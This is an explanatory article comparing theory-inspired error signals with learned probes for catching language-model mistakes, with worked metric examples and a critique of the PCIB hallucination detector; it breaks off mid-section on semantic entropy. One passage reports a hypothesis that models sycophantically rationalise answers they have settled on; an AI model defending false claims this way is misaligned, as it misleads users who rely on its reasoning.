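# Theory-inspired signals versus learned detectors for catching language model errors

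## What failure detectors measure and how they are compared

A failure detector scores how likely each output of an AI model is to be wrong. Language models need one because their wrong answers look like their correct ones. A model with no usable information about when a treaty took effect will usually give a date anyway, in equally fluent prose. If the score is reasonably accurate, software can use it to withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person to check.

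Researchers build these scores in two ways. Some use a theory of what happens when a model errs to choose a fixed formula, which might measure how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. These scores are called theory-inspired signals. Other researchers collect outputs, mark each one right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the model's internal activity. Plausibly, formulas should need few marked examples and keep working when the data changes, while learned detectors should catch errors that no formula was designed to catch. These claims are tricky to test, partly because many detectors combine the two approaches and partly because the usual measures of success can give conflicting results.

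Every failure detector has to work without the correct answer. If the system already had a reference answer, it could return that instead of using the model. External fact-checking helps only in some cases because, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) points out, it depends on knowledge sources that are generally incomplete. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines a detector as a function $f(x, a) \to [0,1]$ of a question $x$ and the model's answer $a$, without the correct answer as an input. A variant runs before the model answers and predicts whether it will fail on the question. Developers do use correct answers when they train and test a detector.

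### Signals that need no training

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step $l$ it assigns a probability $P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$ to every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens so far. The surprisal of the token it actually produced is

$$s_l = -\log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

which is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less expected. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at that step:

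$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

Entropy is the average surprisal expected before the model chooses a token. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is the probability of the full answer, $P(y \mid x) = \prod_l P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$, and its failure score is $1 - P(y \mid x)$. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, ranking answers by this score gives the same order as ranking them by total surprisal.

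In an invented example, a model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "Jane Austen", but the author was George Eliot. Each first name or surname is one token. At the first step, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Jane", 0.4 to "George" and 0.1 to "Charlotte". After "Jane", it gives 0.9 to "Austen" and 0.1 to "Eyre". Using natural logarithms, the surprisals of "Jane" and "Austen" are 0.69 and 0.11, and the token entropies at the two steps are 0.94 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.63. MSP is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the failure score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

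If the other half of the probability were scattered over fifty names, entropy at the first step would rise but MSP would stay the same, because it ignores much of the distribution. Even so, MSP usually beat the entropy-based methods in the question-answering tests of Vashurin and colleagues, who compared more than two dozen methods. They call it a very strong baseline that other studies too often leave out.

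The main weakness of MSP is that it depends on wording. If the model had written "The author is Jane Austen", adding three tokens with probability 0.9 each, MSP would have dropped from 0.45 to 0.33 for the same claim. Semantic entropy addresses this problem by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings vary. Perturbation sensitivity avoids it by measuring how much the output changes when the input is slightly altered.

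### Detectors that learn from labels

While it processes a token, the model computes a vector of activations at every layer, the hidden state. In models of around seven billion parameters this vector typically has 4,096 entries. A learned probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest version is linear:

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

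The developer chooses a layer and a token position, records $h$ for a few hundred or a few thousand outputs labeled correct or incorrect, and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The language model stays frozen. If the hidden state at "Austen" were (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), the weights (1.0, −0.5, 0.4) and the offset −0.6, the weighted sum plus the offset would be 1.0, and the probe's estimated probability of error would be 0.73.

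Probes can also have several layers. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, while a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. Both kinds take very little compute to run, and the paper's linear probe takes under half a millisecond once the hidden state is available.

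An end-to-end detector uses the labels to change a large network, including its internal representations, which a probe leaves fixed. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes one such method, Calibration-Tuning, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed. They fine-tune a language model to predict whether its own answer is correct, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training objective also penalises departures from the model's original output probabilities, so that it can still generate text normally. For the *Middlemarch* answer, such a detector would take in the question, the answer and a query about whether the answer is correct, and might return a 0.80 chance of error.

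Both lines of work have fairly clear origins. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, detected errors using the largest probability from a classifier's softmax, the final step that turns raw outputs into probabilities. Taken literally, this number was a poor estimate of confidence. For example, a network for handwritten digits gave random noise a predicted-class probability of 91%. But mistakes tended to have lower probabilities than correct predictions in images, text and speech, and that was enough to detect many of them. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, objected that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, ran them through a language model, and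 trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, on the model's hidden states. They always tested SAPLMA on a topic absent from its training data. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Three choices behind two names

Choosing between a theory-inspired and a learned detector involves three decisions: what to take from the model, how to combine those readings, and whether to use correctness labels. MSP and SAPLMA differ on all three, so comparing them is a poor way to find out which difference matters.

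Many detectors fall between untrained signals and trained classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods in the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, takes hidden states as input, as a probe does, but uses a formula to measure how far a hidden state lies from the centre of the training data, after correcting for the directions in which that data naturally varies. It needs sample texts but no labels of right or wrong. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe on entropy and MSP, which are classic untrained signals. If the input is a single signal, logistic regression can only stretch, shift or flip it, so unless it flips the signal, the ranking of outputs stays the same and the labels serve only to convert the signal into a probability. With several signals, training uses the labels to set how much each one counts, which can change the ranking.

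*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) describes a more elaborate mixture of theory and learning. The method turns the activations at each layer into a probability distribution. For every ordered pair of layers, it then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how far one distribution is from another. This gives 1,024 numbers for a model with 32 layers, and a set of decision trees learns from labels which patterns in them go with errors. Detectors can also be trained without correctness labels. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes one that gets its training signal from deliberate perturbation.

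| Detector | What it takes from the model | How it combines the readings | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Token probabilities | Fixed formula | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | Fixed formula, fitted to sample texts | None |
| Regression on entropy scores | Token probabilities | Formula, then learned weights | Yes |
| Layer divergences (Badash and colleagues) | Hidden states at all layers | Formula, then decision trees | Yes |
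| SAPLMA | Hidden state at one layer | Small neural network | Yes |
| Calibration-Tuning | The whole network | Fine-tuning | Yes |

If entropy features transfer better than a probe, the reason may therefore be that token probabilities are a more robust source than hidden states, or that a few features are harder to overfit than thousands. Only an experiment that holds the other choices fixed can separate these explanations.

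### Why few features should need few labels

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled answers. A logistic regression on six signals, such as mean entropy and MSP, has seven parameters to fit (six weights and an offset), while a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has 4,097. With more parameters, a classifier can more easily fit chance patterns in those answers.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate a theorem by Thomas Cover about labels assigned by coin flip. When the number of features exceeds half the number of examples, and both are large, a flat boundary will almost surely separate the two classes perfectly. This holds up to about 8,200 examples for the hidden-state probe, which has 4,096 features. For the six-signal regression the limit is about a dozen, a rougher estimate because the theorem concerns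 large numbers. So on 200 answers with random labels, the probe would still score 100% on its own training data, while the regression almost certainly would not.

Imbalanced labels make perfect separation easier. When one class makes up only 10% of the examples, as wrong answers often do, Candès and Sur put the threshold at 0.255 features per example instead of 0.5. At that threshold, 4,096 features can separate about 16,000 examples with random labels. Perfect separation also breaks the fitting procedure, because larger weights always fit slightly better. No best-fitting weights exist, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1.

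Developers respond with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that with the common L2 penalty, on squared weights, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the worst case, but only logarithmically with the L1 penalty, on absolute weights.

This argument makes a pessimistic prediction, because the entries of real hidden states are far from independent coin flips, and error may show up along a few strong directions. *Grounding Probes* exploits this by first applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which hidden states vary most without using correctness labels, leaving fewer weights to fit with the labels. SAPLMA also did better than the theory would suggest. Its network has about 1.09 million weights and was trained on roughly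 five thousand statements, yet it did much better than chance on topics that were not in its training data. Srey and colleagues found hidden-state probes useful with a few hundred labels. A developer can use the parameter count to see where overfitting is possible, but has to test the detector to find out whether it happened.

A detector that uses only six signals gives the same score to any two answers with the same signal values, even if the model's internal states differed when it produced them. For example, a detector that has only entropy and MSP cannot distinguish a confidently wrong answer from a confidently right one if both have the same low entropy and high MSP, and more labels will not help. Badash and colleagues make this criticism of output-based methods in general. The last layer's hidden state contains more information, since the model computes its next-token probabilities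 from it. But entropy is a non-linear function of that state, so a linear probe cannot simply reproduce it, and adding entropy as a feature may give the probe information it could not otherwise use.

### AUROC, PRR and ECE on ten outputs

The *Middlemarch* answer got 0.55 from MSP, 0.63 from mean entropy, 0.73 from the probe and 0.80 from the end-to-end detector. Comparing these numbers directly would be a mistake, if only because entropy is not a probability. Researchers instead ask how well each detector orders a whole set of outputs. Here is a toy set of ten, four of them wrong, sorted from most to least suspect:

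| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Outcome | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong output gets a higher failure score than a random right one. Suppose a detector scores four wrong and six right outputs, which make 24 pairs. If the four wrong outputs score higher than 6, 6, 5 and 2 of the right ones, the wrong output scores higher in 19 pairs, and AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every wrong output above every right one gives 1.

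AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misclassified 1.7% of images. Using its softmax probability to detect these errors gave an AUROC of 0.97, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many flagged cases are errors, was only 0.48.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) follows the way people use detectors. Discard the most suspect output, record the average quality of the rest, discard the next, and so on. In the toy set the share of right answers starts at 0.60 and climbs to 0.67 and then 0.75. It slips to 0.71 when the third rejection throws out a correct answer. The average height of this curve over its ten points is 0.778. An oracle that rejected the four wrong outputs first would reach 0.887, and random rejection stays at 0.600. PRR places the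 detector between the two:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.778 - 0.600}{0.887 - 0.600} \approx 0.62.$$

A negative PRR means that rejecting at random would have worked better. PRR can also use graded quality scores, which matters for summaries and translations. AUROC needs a threshold between right and wrong outputs, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that other studies have set it rather arbitrarily.

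Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the score means what it appears to mean. It sorts the $n$ outputs into bins by stated confidence, here one minus the failure score, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

With two bins, the five most suspect outputs have a mean confidence of 0.25 and 40% of them are correct, a gap of 0.15. The other five have a mean confidence of 0.75 and 80% are correct, a gap of 0.05. ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.10. Srey and colleagues use ten equal-width bins, which would put each toy output in its own bin and raise ECE to 0.36. With only ten outputs, that figure is mostly noise, so ECE needs large test sets.

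A well-calibrated detector can still be bad at detecting errors. A detector that assigned a confidence of 0.6 to every output in the table would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Real methods can also do better on one measure and worse on the other. When Badash and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, ordinary probes were slightly better at telling errors from correct outputs, while the layer-divergence method produced better probabilities by the Brier score, a related measure based on squared error.

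Errors in the correctness labels affect all these measures. For free text, another language model often assigns these labels. Vashurin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label factual claims. In the samples they checked by hand, GPT-4 matched the human labels on 98% of the English claims and on 89% of those in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

### Changing the data

The easiest test is in-distribution, where the training and test examples come from the same dataset. Any other test involves distribution shift, which can be small or large. Azaria and Mitchell changed the topic but kept the form, training a probe on short statements about animals and companies and testing it on equally short statements about cities. A new dataset for the same task is a larger shift, for instance from trivia questions to science questions. A new task, as when Srey and colleagues move probes between open questions, yes-or-no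 verification and multiple choice, changes what counts as an error. The answer format can change too, as when a probe trained on one-line benchmark answers has to judge single claims inside a long biography.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, sort such tests into five grades according to the probe's training data. The data comes from the test dataset itself, from a range of other datasets (some of which share its task), from one other dataset for the same task, from several datasets for a different task, or from just one dataset for a different task. Every probe trains on 1,800 examples, so a drop in performance cannot come from having fewer labels. The researchers acknowledge that the grades do not isolate the effect of changing the task, because a new task usually also brings a new subject, difficulty and answer length.

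The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Ordinary probes ranked narrowly above the layer divergences of Badash and colleagues on familiar data, but on unfamiliar datasets the probes fell behind by up to 2.86 points at ranking errors and 21 points on the Brier score.

The main reason to expect an untrained signal to work in new settings is that it was not fitted to any training data. Its performance can still drop. Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length and found that the PRR of MSP was 0.71 for answers of one or two characters and 0.26 for those above 210. Deploying the signal also requires choosing a cut-off, which does depend on data. MSP shrinks with every added token, so a threshold that suits one-word answers would flag nearly every paragraph. AUROC and PRR do not reveal this problem when computed separately on each dataset, because neither involves a threshold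 on the score.

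## A detector built from predictive coding and the information bottleneck

*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) makes an unusually direct case for theory-inspired signals. Its detector, PCIB, computes a handful of scores based on two theories of how brains and learning systems handle information. PCIB works moderately well with no training, and better once a small classifier has learned from 200 labelled examples how to combine the scores. Bhatt credits the theory for these results and claims that PCIB needs 75 times less data than Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge answers.

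PCIB is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. It takes a question $Q$, a context $C$ and an answer $A$, and tries to catch answers that the context does not support. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, introduced both the judge model and HaluBench, the benchmark that Bhatt used. In HaluBench, an answer counts as faithful if it agrees with the context, even if the context is irrelevant to the question or the answer is false.

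### What the two theories predict

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the prediction errors to revise its expectations. In Bhatt's analogy, the context is the sensory input and the model's expectations are what it learned in pretraining. A model that hallucinates has failed to revise those expectations, so it would have given much the same answer without the context. A detector can check this by running the model with and without the context.

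The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory about what a good summary keeps. Given an input $X$ and something to predict from it, $Y$, the best representation $T$ minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much predictive detail is worth keeping. Bhatt adds a hypothesis: models hold facts in a robust compressed form that survives rewording, while hallucinations are fragile, so a paraphrase can change whether they seem true.

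The hypothesis does not follow from the principle, which does not address whether false beliefs compress badly. A popular myth could be as stable as a fact. *PARALLAX* found a similar pattern with a related signal, the variation in a model's activations across repeated answers. On questions about common misconceptions, the signal's AUROC was 0.27, far below chance, because the model repeated the myths with little variation.

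Predictive coding does not determine whether high or low divergence indicates an error either. In one passage, Bhatt expects factual answers to depend heavily on the context and so to show a large divergence between the two runs. In a later passage, on the "thermodynamics" of hallucination, Bhatt writes that factual answers need minimal divergence because the model's memory already agrees with the context. Both situations occur in practice. PCIB treats large divergence as a sign of a factual answer, so a correct answer that was already in the model's memory can look like an error.

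### The four signals

**Uptake** comes from predictive coding:

$$U = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(A \mid Q, C)\,\|\,P(A \mid Q)\bigr).$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over every answer the model might give, so it depends on the question and the context but not on the answer being tested. In practice, PCIB uses the difference in log-likelihood of the answer's own tokens, roughly $\log P(A \mid Q,C) - \log P(A \mid Q)$. This difference scores the particular answer and, unlike a divergence, can be negative. High uptake is supposed to indicate a factual answer.

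**Stress** comes from the information bottleneck. A language model splits the answer into $n$ claims and paraphrases each one. A separate entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, then judges each version against the context:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_k\Bigl[\mathrm{JS}\bigl(p_i \,\|\, p_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated chance that the context supports claim $i$, and $p_i^{(k)}$ is the same estimate for the claim's $k$-th paraphrase. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms. PCIB is only loosely linked to the theory, because it computes no mutual information and its stress signal measures the stability of the entailment model's outputs rather than anything inside the language model.

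**Conflict** uses the entailment model to ask whether a paraphrased claim $c_i^{(k)}$ contradicts the original answer:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, P(\text{contradiction} \mid A,\, c_i^{(k)}).$$

This formula does not include the context. Conflict can therefore show that a paraphrase drifted from the answer, but not that the answer contradicts its source.

**Rationalization** asks the language model for $M$ explanations of why a claim is true and measures how much their wording overlaps:

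$$R = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Jaccard}(T_j, T_k).$$

The Jaccard similarity of two explanations is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. $R$ is high when the model keeps giving the same explanation.

### One wrong answer, step by step

In one HaluBench example, a two-sentence context places two skyscrapers, 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue, in New York City. The question is which city they are in, and the answer being tested is that they "are located in Albany, New York". The probabilities below are invented.

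Suppose that when the model reaches the city's name, it gives "Albany" a probability of 0.02 and "New" (as in New York City) 0.90 without the context. With the context, these become 0.001 and 0.98. The log-likelihood difference is ln(0.001/0.02) = −3.0 for "Albany" and ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.09 for "New". Uptake ranks the two answers correctly, but the right answer scores near zero because the model already gave it a high probability without the context.

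Next, the language model extracts the claim that both buildings are in Albany and rewords it as "Albany is home to both buildings." The entailment model gives the original a 0.02 chance of being supported and the paraphrase 0.03. If support is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is about 0.0005, so stress is almost zero. A correct claim whose score moved from 0.98 to 0.97 would get the same stress. Conflict is also close to zero, since the paraphrase agrees with the answer. A claim that flatly contradicts the context keeps its low score when reworded, so only uptake catches it among these three signals. Stress should do better on vague or partly supported claims, where a change of wording can change the verdict.

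PCIB had already computed a more obvious warning, the 0.02 probability that the context supports the claim, but it keeps only the change in this probability.

Bhatt also combines uptake, stress and conflict into an Evidence Sufficiency Index, meant to run from 0 to 1 and to measure how reliable an answer is:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{U} + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{K}}.$$

The index uses a harmonic mean so that one bad component sharply lowers the whole score. But low stress and low conflict are good signs. With uptake of 0.09, stress of 0.0005 and conflict of 0.01, the correct New York answer would get an index of about 0.001, which marks it as almost worthless. The index makes sense only if PCIB first inverts stress and conflict, a step missing from the paper. The pseudocode instead gives the classifier a geometric version of the index, for which the paper provides no formula.

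### Three additions with constants set by hand

Bhatt then adds three features. Entity-focused uptake multiplies uptake by a factor that grows with the share of names, numbers and technical terms in the answer:

$$U_{\text{entity}} = U\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\text{entities}}{\text{tokens}}\right).$$

Context adherence combines low stress with a long context:

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{1+S}\,\min\left(1, \frac{\text{words in context}}{200}\right).$$

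The falsifiability score raises conflict when the answer sounds sure of itself:

$$F = K\,\bigl(1 + 0.1\,(n_{\text{definitive}} - n_{\text{hedge}})\bigr),$$

where the two counts cover words like "certainly" and words like "perhaps".

None of the constants (2, 200 and 0.1) comes from predictive coding or the information bottleneck, and Bhatt reports no test of other values. The context in the skyscraper example has 31 words, so context adherence cannot exceed 31/200, or 0.155, for any answer to that question. The answer "New York City" would therefore count as poorly grounded, although the passage clearly supports it. More than ten hedging words would make the falsifiability score negative.

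Entity-focused uptake was the most important feature in the trained models. Bhatt takes this as confirmation that hallucinations are concentrated in names and numbers, and describes the feature as weighting those tokens more heavily. But the formula multiplies the whole answer's uptake by a factor based on the answer's entity density, which depends partly on style. If capitalised words and numbers count as entities, the Albany sentence has 9 entities in 13 words and a multiplier of 2.4, while a bare "New York City" gets the maximum of 3.

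This could matter a great deal on HaluBench, because about two thirds of its examples (10,000 of roughly 14,900) come from HaluEval, an older dataset where wrong answers tend to be full sentences and right ones a few words. *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, an analysis by the data-mapping company Nomic and the makers of HaluBench, plotted the benchmark by the meaning of its answers alone. Right and wrong answers formed separate clusters only in the HaluEval part, so a classifier could do well there without seeing the question or the context. Bhatt does not say how many of the 200 test examples came from HaluEval.

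### Results on 200 examples

The test set has 100 hallucinated and 100 faithful answers. The untrained version of PCIB combines the signals with a preset rule, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns the combination from labels. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.5 on this test set.

| Version of PCIB | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
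|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8017 | 0.7387 | 78.5% |
| Random forest, base signals | 0.8274 | 0.8448 | 78.0% |
| Random forest, base signals plus additions | 0.8669 | 0.8595 | 81.5% |

An AUROC of 0.80 without training is respectable. *PARALLAX* tested other detectors on 500 HaluBench examples using Llama-3.3-70B. Its perturbation method, which needs no correctness labels, reached 0.68, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.56. PCIB's advantage may be that it compares the model's behaviour with and without the context, which neither of these methods does.

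It is less clear that theory produced the rule for combining the signals. A simple average of them scored 0.48, no better than guessing, and Bhatt concludes that the signals interact in a non-linear way that the theory captures. A simpler explanation is that high uptake is a good sign while high stress and conflict are bad ones, so averaging them cancels much of the information. The paper gives no formula for the rule that scored 0.80. If Bhatt chose it after seeing how alternatives did on these 200 examples, the labels had some influence on the rule even though no classifier was trained. The 78.5% accuracy certainly depends on the labels, since it matches the sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off Bhatt chose because it worked best on the same data.

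With so few examples, the AUROC is also imprecise. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC $\theta$ from $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right outputs:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_r - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_w\, n_r},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

For $\theta = 0.8017$, $Q_1$ is 0.669, $Q_2$ is 0.713 and $\theta^2$ is 0.643. With 100 outputs of each kind,

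$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{0.159 + 99 \times 0.0263 + 99 \times 0.0707}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00098,$$

so the standard error is about 0.031 and a 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86.

Comparisons between two versions of PCIB are more precise than this, because both versions are tested on the same examples and tend to make errors on the same ones. The precision depends on the correlation between their errors, which Bhatt does not report. The additions raised the random forest's AUROC by 0.040. The standard error of that gain would be about 0.028 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.018 at 0.8, so the gain may be noise. Training on the base signals raised AUROC by only 0.026 over the untrained version, too little to establish an improvement even at a correlation of 0.8.

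Some of the paper's claims do not match its own tables. Bhatt writes that the untrained version outperforms every supervised model except one, an ensemble. That is true of the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms at a single cut-off. But all six supervised models in the same table beat the untrained version on AUROC, with scores from 0.813 to 0.841, and on AUPRC, by at least 0.08. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, scores 0.822 in this table and 0.763 in a later one that tests the base signals. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than most of the improvements it discusses. The headline gain of 4.95% is also slightly off, because an increase from 0.8274 to 0.8669 is 4.8%.

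The paper does not describe how training and test examples were kept apart. A random forest usually scores close to 1 on its own training data, so an AUROC of 0.83 suggests that Bhatt held some examples out. By contrast, *HALT-RAG* (2025), which trains a small classifier on entailment scores and simple features of the wording, specifies a five-fold procedure that scores each example with a classifier that was not trained on it.

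### Why rationalization failed

Bhatt found that rationalization did not help separate hallucinations from faithful answers, and attributes this to a kind of sycophancy in which a model that has settled on an answer reasons in support of it instead of criticising it. Explanations of a false claim can then be as consistent with one another as explanations of a true one. Bhatt concludes more broadly that checking a model's reasoning for consistency is a poor way to find errors.

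That explanation is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it. PCIB prompts the model to explain why a claim is true, so a model that coherently defends a false claim is following instructions. Asking whether the claim is true, or for the best case against it, might have given a different result. The overlap measure is also crude, because it gives low scores to explanations that express the same reasoning in different words and high scores to ones that share stock phrases. Bhatt also gives no AUROC for rationalization alone, so we can't tell whether it carried no information or a little.

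### Lynx and the claim of 75 times less data

Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx on 2,400 examples, with another 800 for validation, so the ratio of training examples is 2,400 to 200, or 12. The figure of 75 comes from dividing 15,000 by 200, but 15,000 is roughly the size of HaluBench, which they used to test Lynx.

Even a ratio of 12 overstates how much less training data PCIB needs than Lynx. PCIB's 200 labelled examples come from the benchmark used to test it. Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx on 600 examples from each of four datasets, none of which was HaluEval, the source of most of the test. Lynx still reached 88.4% accuracy on the HaluEval part. PCIB's figures of 200 labels and fewer than a million parameters also cover only its final classifier. The detector depends on a language model and an entailment model that others trained on far more text, and entailment models typically learn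 from large sets of labelled sentence pairs.

Another problem is that Bhatt compares PCIB's AUROC of 0.867 on 200 examples with Lynx's accuracy of 87.4% on the full benchmark. Bhatt notes the mismatch, but the two numbers still look equivalent. PCIB's best version has an accuracy of 81.5%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. That is below Lynx and close to the 80.1% that Ravi and colleagues measured for Llama-3-70B before fine-tuning it into Lynx.

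Ravi and colleagues also made half of the examples in four of HaluBench's six parts by asking GPT-4o to change a correct answer subtly so that it became wrong. When experts checked 50 examples from each of those parts, they agreed with the labels 94% of the time. GPT-4o and other sources wrote the answers, so the language model inside PCIB was processing text it had not written. The test therefore did not examine the behavior the theory describes, in which a model ignores its context while writing.

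### What the 5 milliseconds leave out

Bhatt reports that PCIB takes 5 milliseconds per query, compared with 5 seconds for Lynx, and costs a hundredth as much. For an answer with a single claim, the pseudocode runs the language model twice to compute uptake, generates a list of claims and a paraphrase, and calls the entailment model three times. Rationalization also requires generating several explanations.

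The detector in *Grounding Probes* also has a language model read the context, question and answer, but in a single pass and without generating any text. On an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, that pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 5 milliseconds therefore almost certainly cover only PCIB's final classifier, after other models have produced the signals. Bhatt suggests using PCIB as a low-compute filter that clears 80% of queries and leaves the rest to Lynx. Whether it would use little compute depends on the language model that produces the signals, which Bhatt does not name.

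### What a fairer test would include

The most important missing comparison is with a learned probe trained on the same 200 examples. *PARALLAX* comes closest to providing it, though it did not test PCIB. It trained probes on HaluBench, including a version of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier. The SAPLMA version reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. The best probe did about as well with 20 labels as with 400. If that holds up, using theory did not reduce the number of labels needed on this benchmark.

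However, the study's own probe, DRIFT, has an AUROC of 0.915 on HaluBench in the main results but 0.804 in a table on transfer between datasets, when trained and tested on HaluBench. The lower figure would put DRIFT level with untrained PCIB. A control that compared only the wording of wrong answers and reference answers reached 0.77. This suggests that some of the probes' success, and perhaps some of PCIB's, comes from the style of the answers, which would also help explain why 20 labels were enough.

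A fair test would run PCIB, a probe and a plain entailment score on the same examples, with the same language model and training folds. The entailment score matters because PCIB already computes it, and because it would show whether stress and conflict add anything to a direct check of whether the context supports the claim. Results for HaluEval should be reported separately, with a classifier given only the answer's length and entity density as a control. *OpenHalDet* (2026) could support this comparison because it evaluates detectors based on sampled answers, token probabilities and internal states under one protocol, and accepts new methods through a common interface.

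The test should also use different data, because theory-inspired signals are supposed to transfer well and Bhatt tested PCIB on only one benchmark. Learned detectors already transfer fairly well. The probes in *Grounding Probes*, trained only on a different dataset, scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering. They scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on its dialogues and summaries, where a signal that really followed from theory would have more room to improve on them.

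## Semantic entropy, and the errors it cannot see

Semantic entropy has been tested dozens of times, compared with one small test of PCIB, and its theory makes a clearer prediction. If a model has no usable information about a question, its answer is random, so asking again should often produce an answer with a different meaning. Semantic entropy needs no labels and catches many errors, but it misses any error that the model repeats every time.

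### From ten answers to one number

The standard version, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), has three steps.

First, the model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 1, it draws tokens with roughly the probabilities it computed, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly. The model also answers once at temperature 0.1, and the detector scores that answer.

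Second, an entailment model sorts the ten answers into groups, putting two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

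Third, the detector computes the entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x),$$

where $c$ is a group and $s$ an answer in it. No one can list every possible answer, so the method estimates $P(c \mid x)$ from the samples. The discrete variant simply uses the share of samples in each group. It works about as well and needs no access to token probabilities.

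Suppose the model gets the *Middlemarch* question ten times. Six replies name Jane Austen in various wordings, three name George Eliot and one names Charlotte Brontë. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

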